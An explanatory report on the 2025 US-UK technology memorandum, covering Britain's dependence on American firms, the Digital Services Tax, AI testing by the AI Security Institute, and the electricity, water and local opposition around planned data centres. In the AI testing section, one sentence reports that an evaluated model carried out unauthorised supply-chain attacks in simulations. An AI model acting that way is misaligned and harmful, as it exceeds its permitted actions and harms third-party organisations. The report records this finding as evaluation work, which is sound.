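Contingency planning also appears limited. MPs complained that the National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies to prepare for, leaves out the details of Britain's reliance on big technology companies. According to DIGIT, officials class this reliance as a "chronic" risk, which does not require emergency plans, and keep their analysis confidential. The MPs argued that interference by a foreign state would be sudden and would therefore require emergency plans. People outside government cannot check whether the confidential analysis contains better plans.

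Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) advises the incoming government to change course without breaking with Washington. It argues that relying on closeness to the United States alone "looks less sensible with every passing day". It recommends enough computing capacity under British control to run essential AI services, and shared projects with other mid-sized powers, but rejects any attempt to outbuild the United States or China. *Locked in*, published in November 2026 by the left-leaning think tank IPPR, reaches much the same conclusion. It adds that Washington had asked AI companies to hold back new models from the UK's AI Security Institute, so the United States could restrict even the cooperation that the memorandum promised.

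Ministers share some of the concern about dependence. Kendall warned in a speech that Britain could be left at the "mercy and whim" of a future shaped elsewhere, Kaye reports in *Britain must shape AI future*. She said five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power. The government has a £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*, and a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund for start-ups. But the campaign group The New Contract says more than a third of the companies the fund has backed are American-owned, Information Matters reports. In October, the trade body UKAI still found the government's approach too fragmented, Woollacott (2026) reported in *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*.

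The deal has probably added little to Britain's dependence on American technology companies so far, partly because its two best-known data centre projects stalled. It will add more if the companies build what they promised. British users would have faced the restrictions of June 2026 even without the deal, and the memorandum does not stop Britain from buying elsewhere or working with Europe.

### Was there a hidden price?

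Critics also suspected that Britain had promised something in return for the investment. Davies wrote that the companies "are not charities" and that the terms of the exchange were still unknown. On 17 September 2025, the day before the signing, Nick Dearden of the campaign group Global Justice Now said, "We don't know what we have given away." According to Common Dreams (2025), he feared that American technology bosses wanted Britain to drop the Digital Services Tax, loosen regulation and make mergers easier.

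The Liberal Democrats were more positive about the investment. Their technology spokesperson, Victoria Collins, said on 16 September that investment on this scale was "welcome news", but she wanted ministers to commit to not sacrificing the tax or children's online protections "on the altar of pleasing Donald Trump" (Liberal Democrats, *UK-US tech deal*, 2025).

The memorandum mentions neither subject, and Kendall confirmed that the deal excluded digital tax, as Just Security noted. But her assurance did not cover the wider trade talks.

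### The Digital Services Tax

Britain introduced the Digital Services Tax in 2020 as a stopgap until countries agreed on new international tax rules, but they never did, according to Chatham House's *Putting the Digital Services Tax on the table in US negotiations* (2025). The tax applies to companies with digital revenues above £500 million worldwide and £25 million from British users. The campaign group TaxWatch says it raises about £800 million a year. TaxWatch's *Has the Chancellor agreed a $6 billion tax break* estimates that abolishing it would cost £2.8 billion to £3.5 billion between 2026 and 2029.

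The Spectator's *Will Britain back down on the digital services tax?* (2026) explains that Washington considers the tax discriminatory because the companies that pay it are almost all American. British ministers call it "fair" and "proportionate". Both descriptions have some basis. The tax applies to companies above a certain size, whatever their nationality, but nearly all the companies that large in search, social media and online marketplaces are American.

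The May 2025 Economic Prosperity Deal left Britain's digital services tax unchanged, according to Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade policy. When asked to guarantee that a larger digital trade deal would not affect the tax, Starmer said only that there were "ongoing discussions", TaxWatch reports. Canada gave up its own digital tax in June 2025 to keep its trade talks with Washington going.

American pressure on Britain to drop its digital services tax grew in 2026. In April Trump threatened "a big tariff on the UK" if it kept the tax, according to City AM's *Trump threatens UK tariffs over digital tax row*. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Defends Digital Services Tax as Fair Amid Trump Tariff Threat* (2026) reports that the Treasury defended the tax the next day but added that it was still negotiating a wider economic deal. In June Trump threatened a 100% tariff on countries that planned such taxes,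 according to Lacey's *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* (2026). In August his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the tariff threats were "not a bluff".

Before taking office, Burnham suggested he would be tougher on technology companies than Starmer. But days before he became prime minister, British diplomats told Trump's officials that he would not target American companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). In August his government said it was willing to discuss the tax. Kirkwood cites a Politico report that ministers meant to replace the tax with "a global solution" once one existed. That was the official position from the beginning, and it could keep the tax in place for years because international talks have stalled.

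Twenty-three campaign groups, unions and other organisations, including Global Justice Now and the Trade Justice Movement, wrote to Burnham and his chancellor, John Healey, on 21 September. They asked them to keep the tax, raise its rate, extend it to AI companies and ensure that trade talks leave Britain free to set its own taxes. In the letter, published in Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), the signatories pointed out that Italy and Malaysia had recently expanded their digital taxes, so Canada's retreat was not the only possible response to American pressure.

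Public opinion seems to be on their side. In an August 2025 poll cited by investingLive (2026), two-thirds of Britons, and nearly 80% of Labour voters, wanted the country to enforce its digital tax laws even if this strained relations with Trump. However, the poll came before the threat of a 100% tariff, and people may be less supportive of the tax if keeping it could cost jobs in exporting industries.

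### Online safety and competition rules

In August 2025 Trump wrote that digital taxes, digital services legislation and digital markets regulations were "all designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology" (Coates, 2026, *Trump threatens "big tariff" on UK over digital tax*). Kirkwood thinks the online safety rules may be even more contentious than the tax, and reports that talks on both have stalled.

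Collins's fear for children's protections has not come true so far. Britain has moved against Washington's wishes on online safety. Chatham House notes that Britain banned under-16s from social media in June 2026, going further than Australia, and that the US Embassy warned about the burden on American companies.

Competition policy is harder to judge. Americans for Tax Reform, an American campaign group, complained that the May 2025 trade deal had left Britain's competition rules untouched. But governments can soften enforcement without changing the law, and Starmer's government faced accusations of weakening regulators to look friendly to business. The Centre for European Reform (2025), a think tank, wrote in July 2025 that London "appears to have made concessions" on many of Trump's technology demands, pointing to ministers' public decisions not to copy European rules. Those decisions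 came before the technology deal, and ministers had their own reasons for them, including the hope of faster growth.

### What Britain has conceded so far

Britain still had the tax in late October 2026, and its online safety rules had become stricter. The known concessions are smaller: the diplomats' reassurances and the offer to discuss the tax. There may be a third, since Armstrong (2026), in *Warehouse tax ‘dropped over fears of Trump trade war’*, reports a claim that Burnham abandoned a planned warehouse tax because he feared American retaliation.

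There is no public evidence that Britain gave any of this in exchange for the companies' pledges. Washington has mainly applied pressure by threatening tariffs, including against countries with no technology deal. When the United States suspended the deal, Global Justice Now warned against further concessions, according to IT Pro. That warning still applies, because Britain wants lower tariffs and the deal fully restored, and the tax is one of the few things Washington has openly asked for that ministers could give up quickly.

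## What did critics say the deal left out on AI safety, energy, water and work?

The day after the signing, Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London body that researches the social effects of AI, wrote that the deal seemed to be about attracting American investment "rather than advancing collaboration on goals such as AI safety". He also asked what local communities would get in return for their land and electricity. Few other critics raised AI safety that week. Most were worried about dependence on American companies, the Digital Services Tax and children's safety online.

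### What the governments promised on AI testing

The AI passage of the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* does not use the word "safety". It refers to "secure" innovation and "secure" infrastructure. "Safety" does appear in the nuclear passage, where the governments support "the highest standards of safety, security and non-proliferation". Its absence from the AI passage was unsurprising, because both governments had already removed the word from the names of their AI institutes that year. The memorandum also places no duties on AI developers, and could not have done so because it has no legal force.

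The last item in the deal's list of AI plans is on testing. The two governments want the AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to work towards best practice in measurement and standards for AI models, better understand what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff.

Shared methods would be useful because small differences between tests can change the results. For example, AISI found in 2026 that an AI agent's measured ability changes when testers let it use more computing power. If the two institutes agreed on such details, each could rely on the other's results. But neither could use the clause to demand access to a model, delay its release or make a developer fix a fault. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through other organisations'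 software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI could publish that finding but could not order OpenAI to act on it.

In April 2024, the institutes had agreed to test advanced models jointly and share access to them. Later that year they published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The 2025 memorandum leaves existing agreements in place, but it mentions neither joint testing nor shared access. The White House said the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership, but the memorandum's wording makes only the new focus clear.

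Britain later agreed fuller wording on AI safety with Canada than it had with the US. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists coordinated evaluations and information sharing on "frontier AI risks and capabilities", meaning those of the most advanced models.

The US and UK governments used the word "responsible" only about fusion energy, so Lentini and Adam's description of the deal as promoting "secure and responsible AI standards" is too generous.

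### Access to models before and after the deal

The omission mattered less because AISI did not depend on the memorandum for access to models. Developers give it access voluntarily, partly under separate memoranda. OpenAI signed one with the British government in July 2025, and Google DeepMind agreed a new research memorandum with AISI that December. Shortly before the state visit, AISI said that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it "in-depth model access", including details of their safeguards, for work with CAISI on finding and fixing weaknesses.

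The institutes also kept working together after the United States suspended the deal. In about July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models in cyber capability. AISI lists no other publication since the signing as joint work with CAISI. The US government had its own reasons to want a Chinese model tested, so the assessment is weak evidence of how far Washington would cooperate on testing American ones.

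The Trump administration soon interrupted that cooperation by asking developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month. The administration withdrew its request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

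Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI regained its access after 17 days, but that it has no legal power to make companies share models and only new legislation could give it one. Adding the word "safety" to the memorandum would not have given it that power. Even with a British law, a company might receive conflicting instructions from London and Washington.

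Some campaigners make the opposite complaint, that governments worry too much about advanced models and too little about the harm AI already does. In 2023 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, helped organise an open letter that made this complaint about Britain's first AI safety summit. It could also apply to the memorandum's testing clause, which covers what models can do rather than how employers or public bodies use them. AISI's work is broader than the clause and includes studies of fraud, chatbots that misinform voters and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. But testing models would do little about employers who use software to monitor staff unfairly.

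### "Pro-innovation" policy and the delayed AI bill

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, AISI still could not require a test. Experts warned, according to Just Security, that British leaders had promoted investment and delayed regulation before working out what AI could do for the public.

The memorandum gave critics some reason to expect further delay. The governments said they intended to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", and lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* said the deal could shape British law and regulation for years. Lentini and Adam welcomed this as a chance to develop a "more lenient, innovation-focused AI policy" while balancing the risks. Some of their member companies feared that British policy would stifle innovation.

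Ministers had already postponed the bill by early 2025, so the memorandum did not cause the original delay. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had also already used the phrase "pro-innovation" for its own approach to AI regulation in 2023. The clause may have made ministers more reluctant to bring the bill back, since Washington could have complained that strict rules went against the deal, but there is no public evidence that it did.

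### How much electricity the data centres need

The governments planned to "collaborate closely in the build-out of powerful AI infrastructure", but did not mention the electricity or water it would use. Dan Nicolau, a researcher who thought the deal could bring the public significant benefits, told The Conversation that Britain might not have enough electricity. Lentini and Adam wanted energy policy built into plans for data centres.

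Under the government's plans, British data centres could need at least 6 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, according to The Guardian's *UK departments at odds over energy demands of AI datacentres*. The government estimated that AI computing would produce 34 to 123 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over ten years, or 0.9% to 3.4% of the UK's total emissions. The range is wide partly because it is unclear how quickly the grid will move to clean power. These figures cover the whole country, so the deal's projects account for only part of them.

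*Untimely Atlanticism*, an article critical of the deal in the left-wing magazine *Chartist*, understates the electricity demand from the planned Loughton site. It notes that the planned 50 megawatts (MW) do not include cooling, but relies on Google's Gemini chatbot for the claim that 50 MW could power 30,000 homes. A typical British home uses about 2,700 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, so a constant 50 MW would supply roughly 160,000 homes, five times as many.

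### Lanarkshire's missing power

CoreWeave's project at Chapelhall in Lanarkshire, Scotland, has had the most detailed scrutiny. CoreWeave is developing it with the Scottish company DataVita, whose site there has a capacity of 24 MW today. When the government announced the £8.2 billion complex in January 2026, it promised that on-site renewables would supply all the power, according to Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?*. DataVita said it would use more than 1 GW of renewable capacity, including 800 MW of wind and 400 MW of solar.

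Prolific North reports that a Guardian investigation found internal correspondence in which the government and the developers acknowledged an "issue" with "power provision" while still promising the new energy supply in public. The government now says the complex will connect to the national grid, where new projects wait eight to ten years. It still expects renewables to meet the site's needs "overwhelmingly".

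APRS, or Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a countryside charity, calculated that the planned wind and solar farms would cover 100 square kilometres and supply only half the energy for a 500 MW data centre. At first this looks wrong, because 1,200 MW of wind and solar is more than twice 500 MW. But those are maximum outputs, and wind and solar farms usually produce much less. Over a year, British onshore wind farms average about 27% of their maximum and solar farms about 10%:

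(800 MW × 0.27) + (400 MW × 0.10) = 256 MW

That is about half of 500 MW, so the estimate is reasonable, even though the charity is campaigning against such data centres. The share would be higher if the data centre often ran below full power. But on a still winter night, the complex would have to get almost all its electricity from the grid, batteries or backup generators.

An analyst at an engineering consultancy, who had advised several AI Growth Zone projects, told the Guardian that the figures behind many of them were "at best indicative, and at worst complete bunk". The Morning Star also quotes DataVita's reply that its plan combines new renewable generation, private cables from the generators and a grid connection. That supply could still be fairly clean, but a site connected to the grid is not the self-powered one the government announced.

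### Why new reactors would come too late

The memorandum's nuclear plans could eventually add to Britain's electricity supply, but not in time for the first data centres. Even if regulators had started on the day of the signing and met the targets of two years for design reviews and then one year for site licences, they would not finish until September 2028. Doing both at once could save a year, but construction would still take several more years. Nvidia's partners were supposed to have their chips running by the end of 2026, and Microsoft's pledge ends in 2028.

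Reactors could be more useful to data centres built in the 2030s. The law firm Burges Salmon describes proposals for small reactors, including very small ones to power the expansion of a business park at London Gateway port. It says that closed fossil fuel power stations make good sites because they already have grid connections and land set aside for heavy industry.

Until then, developers that cannot get a grid connection may turn to gas. In a petition to the Scottish Parliament for APRS, Jones (2026) warned that large data centres would probably need on-site gas generators if the grid could not support them. Nscale has discussed power for Loughton with Bloom Energy, whose fuel cells usually run on natural gas.

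### Water

Critics had less evidence about water. Davies pointed to disrupted water supplies near American data centres but gave no figures for any British site.

A data centre's water use depends heavily on how it is cooled. Some systems evaporate water to carry heat away, while others recirculate water or use air. Google said its new data centre at Waltham Cross uses air cooling, which limits its water use to purposes such as kitchens and cleaning. A warning based on American data centres may not apply there. However, air cooling often uses more electricity, so saving water can increase demand for power.

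### Local opposition

Opposition has been especially strong in Scotland, where developers have proposed far more than the deal's one large project. Friends of the Earth Scotland's *Data centres* (2026) counts at least 24 proposed "hyperscale" data centres, its term for those above 100 MW. They range from 200 to 1,000 MW, and none was operating in August 2026. All of Scotland's data centres had a combined capacity of 10 to 30 MW in 2024, according to government estimates that APRS cites.

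The national council of the Scottish National Party (SNP), which governs Scotland, backed a moratorium in July 2026, as Holyrood's *Scotland could block hyperscale data centres over environmental concerns* (2026) reported. According to the law firm CMS, the party's motion put the combined demand of the 24 projects at more than one and a half times Scotland's peak electricity use. That argument applies to all the proposed projects, many of which may never go ahead, and only a small part of it concerns the deal. But Scottish ministers control planning in Scotland, so a moratorium could also affect the UK government's project in Lanarkshire.

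Residents and community councils have raised concerns about electricity and water, and campaigners from Fife took their protest to the Scottish Parliament, according to CMS. Campaigners around Lanarkshire also fear that the AI Growth Zone will spread onto protected green belt, according to STV News' *Campaigners reveal concerns over data centre ‘greengrab’ of land*. APRS's director told The Herald that documents released under freedom of information law show that DataVita's plans extend beyond Chapelhall into South Lanarkshire. A local campaigner called the development "green vandalism on an industrial scale".

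In December 2025, APRS and another charity first asked Scottish ministers to pause all data centre applications. APRS now wants a pause on hyperscale projects and a compulsory environmental assessment for each one. It welcomed recent announcements by the Scottish planning minister but said they did not go far enough. In late November 2026, Holyrood's *Hyper-critical* (2026) described the grassroots campaign as still growing.

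Davies noted that a hyperscale data centre in Buckinghamshire, England, planned before the deal, had also faced local opposition and a legal challenge. He argued that the government should assure people near the new AI Growth Zones that the projects would benefit local economies and public funds.

### What the deal offered workers

The governments' main AI promise on work was to develop "the workforce of the future" and ensure that citizens benefit from AI. They also expected the nuclear plans to create "high-paying jobs". They did not mention unions, consultation with staff or help for people who lose work to AI. Lentini and Adam found the workforce promise vague because each country already had training plans. Britain, for example, planned to train 7.5 million workers by 2030. Lentini and Adam asked what funding the two governments would add and when people would see results.

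Unions appear to have said little about the deal. Unite, GMB and Prospect had a clear interest in the reactor plans because they represent nuclear workers, but any response they made seems to have attracted little attention. The TUC's general secretary, Paul Nowak, welcomed the protection that the earlier Economic Prosperity Deal gave to manufacturing jobs and said that trade deals "must be worker focused", according to the TUC. This suggests how he might have judged the technology deal, though he was not commenting on it.

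The TUC has said much more about AI in general. A month before the signing, the TUC (2025) called for workers to have a say in AI policy at every level. In its evidence to the Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the TUC asked for a legal right to bargain over new technology and for employers to assess how AI will affect their staff. It also cited research from King's College London, which found that British firms whose work is highly exposed to AI had cut employment by 4.5% on average, mostly in junior jobs, while average pay rose by more than £1,300.

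These effects could reach far more people than data centres employ. The Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) says the whole zone will support more than 3,400 jobs. The Scottish National Investment Bank, which is helping to fund the zone's first two data centres, expects them to create about 600 jobs during construction and about 100 permanent ones.
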